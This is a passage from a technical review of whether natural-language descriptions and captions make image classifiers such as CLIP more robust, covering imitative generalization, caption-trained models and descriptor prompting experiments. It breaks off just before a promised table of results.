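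Ngo also did not see how anyone could assign a prior to a text that makes many claims, since the claims may interact in complicated ways. Barnes answered that people would only have to judge whether a change makes the text more or less plausible. She was not sure how serious the problem would be in practice.

He then asked why not just train a model to explain its predictions, and penalize explanations that sound suspicious. Barnes replied that nothing would force such a model to use the reasoning in its explanations. It could describe a wolf-like dog while basing its label on the snow. In her scheme, a text gets a good score only if people who use it arrive at the right labels.

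David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, wondered whether the scheme amounted to asking a person to specify the task. Barnes said that it was meant for cases where a person could not learn from all the data. In those cases, people supply the prior and judge individual examples, and machine learning combines millions of these judgments. Krueger's point did apply to dog breeds. Barnes wrote that in real life one would give the labelers a guide to the breeds, or let them study the labeled photos and make their own notes. Wherever people can already describe the classes, they can skip the search and write the description themselves.

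### The closest experiments

Researchers do not appear to have published a full run of the scheme with human readers. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) uses an idea close to the scheme's central one, but with numbers and simple shapes instead of photographs. In the "number game", people see a few numbers that follow a hidden rule and judge which other numbers up to 100 belong. In Ellis's system, a language model proposes rules in English, such as "powers of two", and the system weights each rule by its prior probability and by how well it fits the examples.

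The fit depends on how many numbers a rule allows. Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. There are seven powers of two up to 100, so random draws from that rule produce these four numbers with probability (1/7)⁴. For the 50 even numbers up to 100, the probability is (1/50)⁴, about 2,600 times lower. But the rule "only 2, 8, 16 and 64" gives (1/4)⁴, about nine times higher than powers of two. As with the huskies, the prior has to assign a low probability to a rule that fits well but that people would find odd.

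Ellis estimated the prior from human judgments. With this prior and only 50 to 100 proposed rules, the system closely matched the average ratings of eight people on examples not used in the fitting. The match was clearly worse when he used computer code instead of English for the rules, even after he fitted a prior for the code too. An earlier method, *latent language*, has no prior and looks for the text that gives the smallest error on the training examples, so it would score the two husky rules equally.

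Ellis also used data from 1,596 people who had learned 112 concepts about colored shapes, such as "green triangles". His system explained 81% of the variation in their answers and came within 3% of their accuracy. On this task, it needed a prior fitted to human judgments to get these results.

This is good evidence that a prior over English sentences can capture how people generalize. It does not address the problem of the model reader, because the system translated each sentence into a program and ran it on exact numbers or shapes. Ellis explicitly left out concepts such as "dog" that depend on perception, and programs of this kind cannot decide whether an animal in a photo looks like a wolf.

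A cheaper version of the scheme might use a language model's prior instead of a human one, but *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) gives a reason for caution. In the number game, people used both rules and similarity and could generalize from a single example, while language models relied more on mathematical rules and needed more examples.

Telling a model which hypotheses to consider can narrow this gap. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) tested whether models are sensitive to examples that fit a narrow rule too neatly for chance. If the rule were just "even numbers", for example, four powers of two would be an unlikely sample. Models became more sensitive to such coincidences when the prompt described the possible rules, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then matched people almost perfectly in the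 number game. But the prompt also narrowed the options to the kinds of rules the researchers used to analyze the answers, so it already supplied part of what a human prior would provide.

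## Whether learning from captions makes vision robust, 2019 to 2026

Imitative generalization needs a person to read the description and apply it to new photos. An approach that takes less human work is to use text only during training, to steer a network toward useful visual features. The network then classifies images without any text. Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019) tested this approach, which they called *language-shaped learning*, in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*.

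Their network solves *few-shot* tasks, where it gets only a few examples of each new class. It turns every image into a vector and averages the vectors of a class's examples to get a *prototype*. It then assigns a new image to the class with the most similar prototype. During training, a second network also has to produce the class's description, word by word, from the prototype. Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

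L_CLS + λ L_NL

L_CLS is the classification loss. L_NL is high when the second network gives the real descriptions a low probability, and λ sets its weight. To lower L_NL, the image network has to keep the features that the descriptions mention, such as the color of a bird's belly. The researchers discard the second network after training. The text therefore provides only a side task, like the concepts in Koh and colleagues' multitask network, and the classifier can still use features that no description mentions.

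On CUB, the network trained on 100 bird species and then had to tell apart five unfamiliar ones after seeing one photo of each. With 20 descriptions per training species, its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.2%. On ShapeWorld, a set of artificial pictures of two shapes in a spatial relation, its accuracy rose from 60.6% to 67.3%. Latent language, an earlier method that classifies with a description generated at test time, scored 66.6% on ShapeWorld and 54.0% on CUB. Some of its bird descriptions contained errors, such as the wrong beak color.

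Mu and colleagues also shuffled the captions across tasks so that they no longer matched the pictures. This hurt the network on ShapeWorld, but on birds it did no worse than a network trained without text. The researchers concluded that language was less important for birds and thought that lists of attributes would probably bring similar gains. The test species were new but the photographs were of the usual kind, so the experiment provides little evidence about shortcuts.

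### Descriptions in place of labels

*Semantic Supervision* (Hanjie, Deshpande and Narasimhan, 2022) replaced the labels with text. The last layer of an ordinary classifier holds one vector per class, which starts out as random numbers. SemSup, the paper's method, instead uses a text encoder to compute each vector from a class description, such as "The cat is a small carnivorous mammal". Each training step uses a randomly chosen description for every class. A user can add a class later by writing a description.

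The descriptions did not help SemSup on classes it had seen in training. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, it scored 73% and a standard classifier scored 74%. On classes missing from the training data, which a standard classifier cannot handle, SemSup scored 61.0% with descriptions and 58.5% when Hanjie and colleagues gave it only the class names, a difference that was not statistically significant.

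Models can also learn shortcuts from text. When SemSup was trained with a single fixed description per class, it scored 72% with those descriptions but 47% with new descriptions of the same classes. The researchers suspect that it had learned accidental features of the wording. When trained with several descriptions per class, its accuracy fell only from 73% to 71%. On unseen classes from Animals with Attributes 2, structured lists of attributes gave higher accuracy than natural-language descriptions (40.0% versus 32.3%).

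### The size of CLIP's advantage

Neither method had shown that text protects a model against distribution shift. CLIP seemed to do so in 2021. The announcement OpenAI's *CLIP* compares it with ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. The two models are equally accurate on ImageNet itself:

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
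| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch give the fairest comparison because they use all 1,000 ImageNet classes. From ImageNet to ImageNet-Sketch, ResNet-101's accuracy fell 51 points and CLIP's fell 16. The other three sets have fewer classes, which makes guessing easier. One of them, ImageNet-A, consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so ResNet-101, a very similar network, was bound to do badly on it.

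*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift. Language was an obvious candidate for the cause, because years of work on training methods had produced no comparable gain on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, and the first models to achieve one had learned from text. But CLIP's training images were also far more varied, and its creators left open whether the language or the images were responsible. Most of the advantage disappeared when they fitted CLIP's image features to ImageNet's labels.

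### Five possible causes

Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the text used in training, the text used at test time, and the *contrastive* loss, which trains the model on matched and mismatched pairs of images and text.

Earlier work had ruled out the number of images as the explanation for effective robustness, because training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged.

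To isolate the effect of text, the researchers needed images with both captions and labels. Many ImageNet photos came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them and called the resulting dataset ImageNet-Captions. The text contains the class name for 94% of these images, but much of the other text is only loosely related to the picture. For instance, a photo of a rocking chair has the title "Silent rocker" and a remark about somebody's mother leaving the building.

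They then trained the same kind of image network on these photos, once with captions and CLIP's loss and once with ordinary labels. The label-trained networks also learned from smaller random samples, which makes it possible to compare models of similar accuracy:

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
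| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Labels, 40% of images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Labels, all images | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |

The caption-trained model scores between the models in the second and third rows on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R. It does slightly worse than both on sketches and slightly better on ObjectNet. Captions therefore made little difference to robustness at a given ImageNet accuracy, and training on labels took roughly a third as many images to reach that accuracy.

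The text encoder in this experiment had been trained on fewer than half a million captions, so perhaps it had not learned enough language. Fang and colleagues repeated the training with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had been trained on 400 million. Accuracy on ImageNet rose to as much as 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve.

Replacing each caption with a short sentence that contained only the class name, like "a photo of a payphone", raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 50.5%, slightly above the label-trained network's 48.7%. For this task, the extra words in the captions had mostly hindered learning.

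The second main experiment instead removed most of the language from a dataset on which CLIP does become more robust. YFCC-15M contains 14.8 million Flickr photos with English text. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to match two altered versions of the same picture, such as two crops. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the photos whose text contained exactly one, and used that name as the label. This left 1.7 million photos, or 11.4% of the total, for ordinary classification training.

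The resulting model, which used the captions only for labels, scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. CLIP, trained on all the images and full captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, and both were more robust than models trained on ImageNet.

The text used at test time did not explain the robustness either. In more than 100 experiments, the researchers varied the class names and the sentences around them, and added random words. Some versions raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Random guessing has the same effect. If a model that scores 75% on the standard test and 63% under shift guessed at random among 1,000 classes on half the images, it would score about 37.5% and 31.5%. Its drop would shrink from 12 points to 6, even though it did worse on both tests.

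The contrastive loss also did not explain the gain, since models trained on ImageNet with several image-only contrastive methods showed little or no effective robustness. The remaining explanation was the variety of the training images, which Fang and colleagues concluded accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness.

The variety of CLIP's training images helped partly because some of them closely resembled the test images, but these close matches were not the main reason for its performance. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this with LAION, an open collection of captioned web images. The researchers removed training images until the remaining ones were no more similar to a test set than ImageNet's training images are. CLIP's accuracy fell most on ImageNet-Sketch, by 11% of its previous value, and on ImageNet-R, by 6%.

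Language still has an indirect role in Fang and colleagues' account: it makes it easier to collect varied images, which then make the model robust. Labeling images requires a fixed list of classes and people who apply it consistently, whereas photos on the web often already come with text. CLIP can learn from all of YFCC-15M, including the nearly 89% of photos that the search for class names discarded.

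### When captions beat images alone

Flickr captions are a weak test of what descriptions can do, because people rarely write down what anyone can see in the photo. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, studied how the content of captions affects learning. They compared CLIP with SimCLR, using the same image network, training images and image alterations for both. The main remaining difference was whether the network had to match an image with its caption or with another altered version of the same image.

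The researchers then froze each image network and trained a simple classifier on its features for each of 12 other tasks, such as recognizing aircraft, flowers and pets. This measures how useful the features are for new tasks, not effective robustness.

The first comparison used COCO, a set of about 120,000 images, each with five captions by crowdworkers who were told to describe the important parts of the scene. SimCLR averaged 56.0% on the 12 tasks and CLIP averaged 57.5%. CLIP's average rose to 61.3% when each training step used one of an image's five captions at random instead of the same one every time.

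When captions were less helpful, training on them gave worse results than training on images alone. On 100,000 images from YFCC, SimCLR, which uses no captions, scored 55.5%, and CLIP scored only 34.7%. Replacing the original captions with ones generated by BLIP, a captioning model, raised CLIP to 54.8%, and using five generated captions per image raised it to 58.8%. The images were the same throughout, so the original captions caused the poor result. Santurkar and colleagues estimate that one image with a COCO caption is worth about five captioned images from YFCC.

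A large dataset can partly make up for poor captions. CLIP overtook SimCLR at around 50,000 images on COCO but only at around 500,000 on YFCC. Beyond that point, giving SimCLR more images did not close the gap.

Consistent wording helped too. The researchers built artificial COCO captions from lists of the objects in each image. CLIP scored 59.2% when these captions named every object and always used the same word for each, higher than with one human caption per image. It scored 56.6% when the artificial captions left out some objects and switched between synonyms. But with five captions per image, CLIP scored about two points higher with human captions than with artificial ones, so the human captions contained something useful beyond the names of the objects.

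Part of the benefit of multiple captions came from varied wording alone. When GPT-J, a language model, paraphrased a single COCO caption five times, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 58.9%, a little over a third of the gain from five human captions. GPT-J had no access to the images, so it could not add facts about them.

These results are compatible with those of Fang and colleagues, because good captions can make a network's features more useful, and so improve its accuracy on many tasks, without making it more robust than other networks with the same accuracy.

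### The backgrounds CLIP learned from the web

Most of the tests that made CLIP look robust were designed with ImageNet models in mind. Web images have their own spurious correlations. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test called CounterAnimal to find them. They collected animal photos from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, and labeled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a CLIP model trained on LAION on the photos and kept the 45 classes whose accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each class, the photos with the highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group.

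This model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. Across all classes, its accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0%. All 20 other CLIP models tested also did worse on the hard group, by 9 to 24 points. Larger models generally lost less accuracy, but more data alone made little difference. A mid-sized CLIP model lost 20.9 points after training on 400 million LAION images and 20.0 points after training on 2 billion. It lost 14.4 points after training on 2 billion images from another collection that was filtered more carefully.

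Models trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than similarly accurate CLIP models, the reverse of the usual result. However, Wang and colleagues had selected the photos using a CLIP model's failures, just as ImageNet-A's photos were selected using a ResNet-50's. Each test puts models like the one used for selection at a disadvantage. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that different CLIP models share weaknesses, but not that they are less robust overall. *From What to How* (2025), which used both known ImageNet shortcuts and newly found CLIP failures, reported that CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than simple linear classifiers.

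The backgrounds may not explain the whole gap either. A vulture against the sky is usually flying, while one in a tree is perched, so the bird itself looks different. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the animal from its surroundings, and two strong CLIP models still had gaps of about 10 and 6 points.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to find the cause of each error. Their method divides an image into regions, hides one region at a time from CLIP's internal processing, and measures how much the match with the predicted class falls. An error counts as background-driven if the important regions lie mainly in the background. The CLIP model they examined got 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong, but the background-driven shares were nearly the same, at 6.2% and 7.3%. Most errors were confusions between similar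 animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The background could still have decided some of those cases, even if most of the evidence came from the animal.

Agarwal and colleagues changed the background directly, using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 different settings each. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, though it hardly fell for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. The editing may have made some objects harder to recognize, but CLIP shows the same tendency on Waterbirds, which uses cut-out photographs instead. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. The problem was smaller than in Sagawa and colleagues' networks.

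### Language guidance with ordinary labels

In October 2026, Gowda, Jain and colleagues returned to small networks and ordinary labels in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*. They kept the training images the same and added help from a pretrained language model in two ways.

*Explicit guidance* uses one description per class. A language model turns each description into a vector, and the similarities between these vectors become a target for the image network. Suppose the descriptions of a leopard and a cheetah have a similarity of 0.8, and those of a leopard and a truck 0.1. The network is trained to produce image features with roughly the same pattern of similarities, while also learning to predict the labels. As in a concept bottleneck, the text reaches the network only as a table of numbers, here with one number for each pair of classes.

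*Implicit guidance* uses no descriptions. It inserts part of a language model between the image network and the final classifier, and keeps that part's weights fixed while the rest of the network trains. The idea is that layers trained on text might also transform image features usefully.

For the tests under distribution shift, the networks trained on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet:

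| Training | TinyImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 58.7% | 10.6% | 1.9% |
| Explicit guidance | 65.6% | 15.0% | 2.9% |
| Implicit guidance | 60.0% | 12.1% | 2.4% |

Both methods also helped when the training data contained a planted shortcut. On Waterbirds, accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 12.5% to 18.2% with explicit guidance and 20.2% with implicit guidance, so the networks still got about four in five of these images wrong. The gains were larger on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The task was to tell men from women, and nearly all the blonde people in the training images were women. Overall accuracy rose from 61.3% to 72.1% with explicit guidance and 75.9% with implicit guidance.

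Gowda and colleagues also tested networks on images whose shape suggested one class and whose texture suggested another. Networks with language guidance chose the shape's class more often and the texture's class less often than the ordinary network did. The language-guided networks also performed better when the researchers repainted whole images in other styles.

The researchers then tested whether the meaning of the text was responsible, by running explicit guidance with the descriptions assigned to the wrong classes and with class names only. They did this for CelebA and for DN4IL, on which a network learns the same classes in six successive styles, including photographs, paintings and sketches:

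| Version | CelebA | DN4IL |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 61.3% | 24.2% |
| Wrong descriptions | 68.9% | 24.8% |
| Class names only | 70.0% | 26.3% |
| Correct descriptions | 72.1% | 27.7% |

On CelebA, wrong descriptions produced 7.6 points of the 10.8-point gain, and even a language model with random weights produced 6.0. Most of the gain therefore came from *regularization*, meaning that the additional loss constrained the network in a way that helped whatever the text said.

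The remaining points on CelebA are not good evidence that the descriptions' meaning matters either, because the task has only two classes. The target similarity is always 1 for two photos of the same class, and for two photos of different classes it is the similarity between the two descriptions. The wording can therefore affect training only through that one number, which would stay the same if the two descriptions were swapped.

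The DN4IL results are the study's best evidence that the content of the text matters. Wrong descriptions brought only 0.6 points of the 3.6-point gain, while class names alone brought 2.1, more than half. The score also depends on how well a network remembers earlier styles while it learns new ones, so it doesn't measure only robustness.

For implicit guidance, the researchers shuffled the weights inside the language model's layers, which should have destroyed most of what the model had learned about language. The network still scored 70.9% on CelebA, about two-thirds of the way from 61.3% to 75.9%.

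Gowda and colleagues' gains on ImageNet-R do not necessarily contradict Fang and colleagues, who found that text adds no robustness when the images stay the same. Only Fang and colleagues compared models of equal ordinary accuracy. Gowda and colleagues' explicit guidance raised accuracy by 6.9 points on TinyImageNet and 4.4 on ImageNet-R. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, increasing the share of labeled images from 60% to 100% raised accuracy by 7.5 points on ImageNet and 4.9 on ImageNet-R, with no text involved. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that guidance improved the network in general without adding much effective robustness.

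The results on planted shortcuts go beyond what Fang and colleagues tested. They studied natural changes between image collections, where no single cue is known to mislead the model, and used captions of individual photos instead of class descriptions. Language guidance may help more when there is a strong shortcut to counteract. Gowda and colleagues did not try wrong descriptions on Waterbirds, ImageNet-R or the texture test, so it is unclear how much the gains on these tests depended on what the text meant.

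## Class descriptions as prompts, from 2022

Users can give CLIP class descriptions after it has been trained, whereas Gowda and colleagues needed them during training. In 2022, two research groups had a language model write the descriptions, hoping to steer CLIP toward the features a person would look for.

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model that handles only text, for useful features to recognize each class in a photo. For a hen, its list included two legs, a small body, and red, brown or white feathers. Each item is a *descriptor*. They joined every descriptor to the class name, as in "hen, which has two legs", and defined the score of class c for image x as the mean similarity over its sentences:

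s(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) Σ φ(d, x)

D(c) is the set of sentences for class c, |D(c)| is their number, and φ(d, x) is CLIP's similarity between sentence d and image x. Because the score is a mean, a class gains no advantage from having a longer list. A hen with hidden legs can also still score well on its feathers. Menon and Vondrick kept the class name in every sentence because many descriptors are relative, so that a mouse's "long tail" is shorter than an elephant's "short tail".

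With ViT-B/32, a small CLIP model, adding descriptors to the bare class name raised accuracy from 58.5% to 63.0% on ImageNet and from 51.9% to 55.5% on ImageNetV2. But CLIP does better with a short sentence such as "A photo of a hen" than with the bare name. Sentences of this form, without descriptors, give about 62.0% on ImageNet, so most of the gain came from the weak baseline.

Descriptors helped more with things whose names CLIP had never seen. Menon and Vondrick added pictures of the game Wordle and of the Ever Given, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal, to ImageNet's test images. Both became widely known after CLIP was trained. When CLIP searched by name, it found no Wordle pictures and only one of the ship, which had its name written on the hull. With GPT-3's descriptors, it found all the pictures of both. The test involved only a handful of pictures, but the names cannot explain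 this result.

A person can also edit the list of descriptors. GPT-3's descriptors for a wedding included a groom in a tuxedo, and the classifier often missed weddings from outside the West. Menon and Vondrick added lists that mentioned a dashiki or a kimono instead, and accuracy on those weddings rose considerably. However, they counted a photo as a wedding if any of the lists scored highest, which also gave that class more chances to be chosen.

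The second method, CuPL, uses whole sentences. In *What does a platypus look like?*, Pratt, Covert and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 five questions about each ImageNet class and collected ten answers to each question, such as "A tree frog looks like a small frog with large eyes." They averaged the vectors of the 50 sentences to get one vector per class. They compared CuPL with a stronger baseline, the 80 sentence templates that CLIP's creators had written by hand for ImageNet. With a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, CuPL scored 76.7% on ImageNet, the templates 75.5%, and Menon and Vondrick's method 75.0%. Over 15 datasets, CuPL raised the average from 73.4% to 74.8%, with the largest gain, 6.5 points, on photos of textures.

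Pratt and colleagues also looked for signs that CLIP uses the details in the sentences, by estimating how much each region of a picture contributed to the choice between two similar classes. GPT-3's sentences about the Schipperke, a small black dog, mention its tail ten times, and the tail mattered much more with these sentences than with the templates. Across many animals, body parts mentioned often tended to matter more too. This is evidence that the words direct CLIP to parts of the image, but it does not measure how much of the accuracy gain came from that.

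### Why the class name can dominate

Xue, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees*, measured how strongly CLIP responds to the class name and the descriptor in a sentence like "a bird with a red beak". On average over six datasets, replacing the correct class name with a wrong one lowered the cosine similarity (multiplied by 100) by 5.91, and replacing a fitting descriptor with an unfitting one, such as "blue wheels", lowered it by 0.23.

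Take a photo of a mallard and two classes, mallard and rooster. The mallard's descriptors are "a green head" and "webbed feet", and the rooster's are "a red comb" and "long tail feathers". Suppose that the right name gives a similarity of 27.0 and the wrong name 21.1, and that a descriptor adds 0.2 if it fits the photo. If the parts simply add up, the mean scores are:

| | Correct descriptors | Descriptors swapped |
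|---|---|---|
| "Mallard" | 27.2 | 27.0 |
| "Rooster" | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| Probability of mallard | 99.8% | 99.7% |

After the swap, the classifier compares the photo with "a mallard, which has a red comb", and still labels it "mallard" with almost the same confidence. Adding more descriptors would not change this, because the name is in every sentence and so its full effect remains in the mean.

Descriptors can decide the answer when the class names score nearly the same. Suppose the other class is the gadwall, a similar duck, and the names alone score 26.9 for "mallard" and 27.0 for "gadwall", so the model mislabels the mallard. A green head adds 0.2 to the mallard's score, which corrects the mistake. Webbed feet would add 0.2 to both scores, so the model would still choose "gadwall".

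### Random words instead of descriptors

If the name does most of the work, nonsense might serve as well as a description. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested this with a method they called WaffleCLIP. It keeps the form of Menon and Vondrick's sentences but fills them with random words and characters, as in "A photo of a waffle, which has jmhj, !J#m." Every class gets the same kind of nonsense, usually 30 pieces of it. The plain version of CLIP in their comparison used "A photo of a waffle." These are the averages over eight datasets with ViT-B/32:

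| Text added to the class name | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptors | 58.56% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| The same random sample of descriptors for every class | 58.16% |
| Descriptors with their words scrambled | 57.55% |
| Descriptor lists swapped between classes | 55.03% |

Random text matched the descriptors on average. With two other CLIP models, the descriptors were ahead by 0.2 and 0.6 points.

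Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging. The vector for a single sentence partly reflects incidental details of its wording, so the mean over many sentences is a more stable estimate of what the class name means. The variation has to come from the text, since adding random numbers directly to the class vectors did not help. Random text did slightly better than 30 of the hand-written templates, averaging 56.3% compared with 55.6% over eleven datasets.

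The last row of the table shows that the content of the descriptors still affects CLIP's answers. Swapping the lists lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and left CLIP less accurate than with no descriptors. The loss depended heavily on the dataset. Accuracy fell by 9.7 points on satellite images and 3.5 on ImageNet, but it hardly changed on the birds of CUB (52.47% to 52.52%), where CLIP gained as much from descriptions of the wrong species as from those of the right one. One likely reason for the difference is that descriptors often contain words closely tied to their own class. A school bus's list mentions a stop sign, which would be out of place in a description of a hen. The lists for different birds are similar, so swapping them introduces no such foreign words.

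Roth and colleagues also replaced the mean over descriptors with the maximum, so that each class was scored only by its best-matching sentence. They reasoned that one well-chosen detail should be enough if CLIP made use of it. Over eleven datasets, the mean gave 56.1%, the maximum 54.7%, and plain CLIP 55.0%. Pets were an exception, with 88.0% for the maximum and 86.5% for the mean. The overall result supports the averaging explanation but does not prove it. "Has feathers" may be the best match for many birds, so even a viewer who understood every descriptor could do badly by relying on only one.

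Another comparison counted *label flips*, the images where adding text to the class name changed CLIP's answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Descriptors corrected more mistakes than random text but also introduced more new ones, even on datasets where random text was more accurate. The two kinds of text therefore affect CLIP differently, even though their average accuracy is almost the same.

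One kind of meaningful text, the name of a category shared by all the classes in a dataset, clearly helped. Roth and colleagues had GPT-3 name the category and added it to the prompt, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle." This raised plain CLIP's average from 57.3% to 59.0%, more than the descriptors did. The category name clarifies that a "boxer" among pets is a dog and not an athlete, but it doesn't describe what the class looks like. Adding descriptors to a combination of category names and random text raised the average from 59.5% to 60.2% on the eight datasets but did not help on three others.

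### Accuracy under distribution shift

Menon and Vondrick had presented their gain on ImageNetV2 as an improvement under distribution shift. In Roth and colleagues' comparison with the better baseline, descriptors raised ViT-B/32's accuracy by 1.1 points on ImageNet and by the same 1.1 points on ImageNetV2. Since accuracy on the two normally rises together, this is no sign of effective robustness. Three harder test sets gave these results:

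| Text | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 65.97% | 40.73% | 29.63% |
| With descriptors | 65.12% | 41.09% | 29.19% |
| With random text | 67.31% | 42.00% | 31.52% |

Descriptors lowered accuracy slightly on two of the sets and raised it slightly on the third. Random text raised accuracy on all three, by 1.3 to 1.9 points. If this was the same CLIP model that had gained 1.1 points on ImageNet, descriptors reduced its effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

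These sets contain no single planted shortcut, so they do not test whether a description can keep CLIP from using the background. The class name itself may make that harder. *SAGE* (2025) points out that a caption like "a photo of a landbird" does not mention the land in the picture, so a model can learn to associate the name with land. Adding "a pointed beak" would not remove that association. Prompts that name the background are meant to address it directly.

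### Descriptors that separate similar classes

The mallard example suggests that ordinary descriptors add so little because many of them also fit the most similar classes. Esfandiarpoor and Bach (2023), in *Follow-Up Differential Descriptions*, note that brown feathers distinguish a sparrow from a goldfinch but not from a wren. A wren is also brown, so the useful feature is the sparrow's conical bill.

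The FuDD method classifies each image twice. In the first round, CLIP uses ordinary prompts to find the most likely classes, for example the top ten. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, describes the visible differences between each pair of these classes. In the second round, CLIP uses those descriptions to choose among the same classes.

FuDD beat descriptors like Menon and Vondrick's by an average of 1.4 points across 12 datasets with a small CLIP model, and by 2.4 points with a large one. A 14-point gain on satellite images accounted for nearly half of the 2.4-point average. Esfandiarpoor and Bach also compared FuDD's descriptions, which point out differences between classes, with descriptions of the same classes that do not. FuDD's descriptions did better on all nine datasets tested, by about one point on average.

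That comparison is better evidence for the value of meaning than a gain over plain CLIP, because both versions describe the classes. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues, 2024) lists results on seven datasets for both FuDD and WaffleCLIP, which uses random text. FuDD also scored higher on all seven, by 1.3 points on average. But it used as many as 1,842 descriptions per class and WaffleCLIP only 30, so some of the lead could come from averaging over more sentences.

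Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors*, checked how much the number of descriptors matters. CLIP ranked the correct bird first for 51% of CUB's photos but in the top five for 83%, so most of its mistakes were between a few similar species. For each class, they found the classes with the most similar names in CLIP's text encoder and asked GPT-4o how to tell the class apart from those. Average accuracy over 13 datasets was 57.6% for plain CLIP, 58.8% with random text, 59.1% with ordinary descriptors and 60.0% with these comparative descriptors.

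Comparing a class with several others produces a longer list of descriptors. When Lee and colleagues limited both methods to five randomly chosen descriptors per class, the comparative descriptors scored 58.7% and the ordinary ones 58.3%. The comparative method's lead shrank from 0.9 points to less than 0.4.

They gained more by filtering the descriptors, which raised the average from 60.0% to 62.4%. The filter keeps the descriptors that best match the average photo of the class, so it needs labeled photos, though one per class was enough to reach 60.9%. Han, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Visual Explainers*, also use feedback from labeled images. In their method, a language model receives a list of the classes CLIP confuses, replaces the least useful descriptors, and keeps the new list if accuracy improves. This can catch errors such as the "short stubby beak" that a language model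 had given the cactus wren, whose beak is long and curved. But because both methods also learn from photos, their gains can't be attributed to the descriptions alone.

### Matching descriptors to parts of the image

Another reply is that the descriptors are fine but CLIP should not compare them with a single vector for the whole image, because a detail like the color of a beak may barely affect that vector. Xue and colleagues therefore cut random crops from each image and compare the set of crops with the set of descriptors, since a beak that is small in the whole image fills much of a crop of the head.

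The method compares the set of crops with the set of descriptors using the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest total distance at which the two sets can be paired, where the distance between a crop and a descriptor is one minus their cosine similarity. Suppose one crop shows a mallard's head and another its feet, and the descriptors are "a green head" and "webbed feet". Each crop has a similarity of 0.30 with its own descriptor and 0.20 with the other. A plain average over all four pairs gives 0.25. The earth mover's distance pairs each crop with its own descriptor, giving a distance of 0.70, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.30. With this measure, a class scores well only if each of its descriptors matches some part of the picture.

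Xue and colleagues report promising results with this method. However, averaging over many views of an image can raise accuracy by itself, as averaging over sentences can. A control like WaffleCLIP's, using the same crops with random text, would isolate the effect of the descriptors' meaning.

### Tests without the class name

*PEEB* (Pham, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested what CLIP gets from descriptions by varying the names and descriptors in Menon and Vondrick's method on CUB. With names and correct descriptors, CLIP's accuracy was 53.8%. It was still 52.9% when the descriptors came from random other species. With correct descriptors but no names, accuracy fell to 5.9%, compared with 0.5% for guessing. It was only 7.7% when the descriptors were kept but scientific names replaced the common ones, such as *Passerina ciris* for the painted bunting.

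Baron, Tankel and colleagues (2024), in *Real Classification by Description*, replaced each class name with a general word such as "bird". They tried short descriptors in Menon and Vondrick's style and longer, free-form sentences. The results for CUB from the three studies show how much the kind of text matters:

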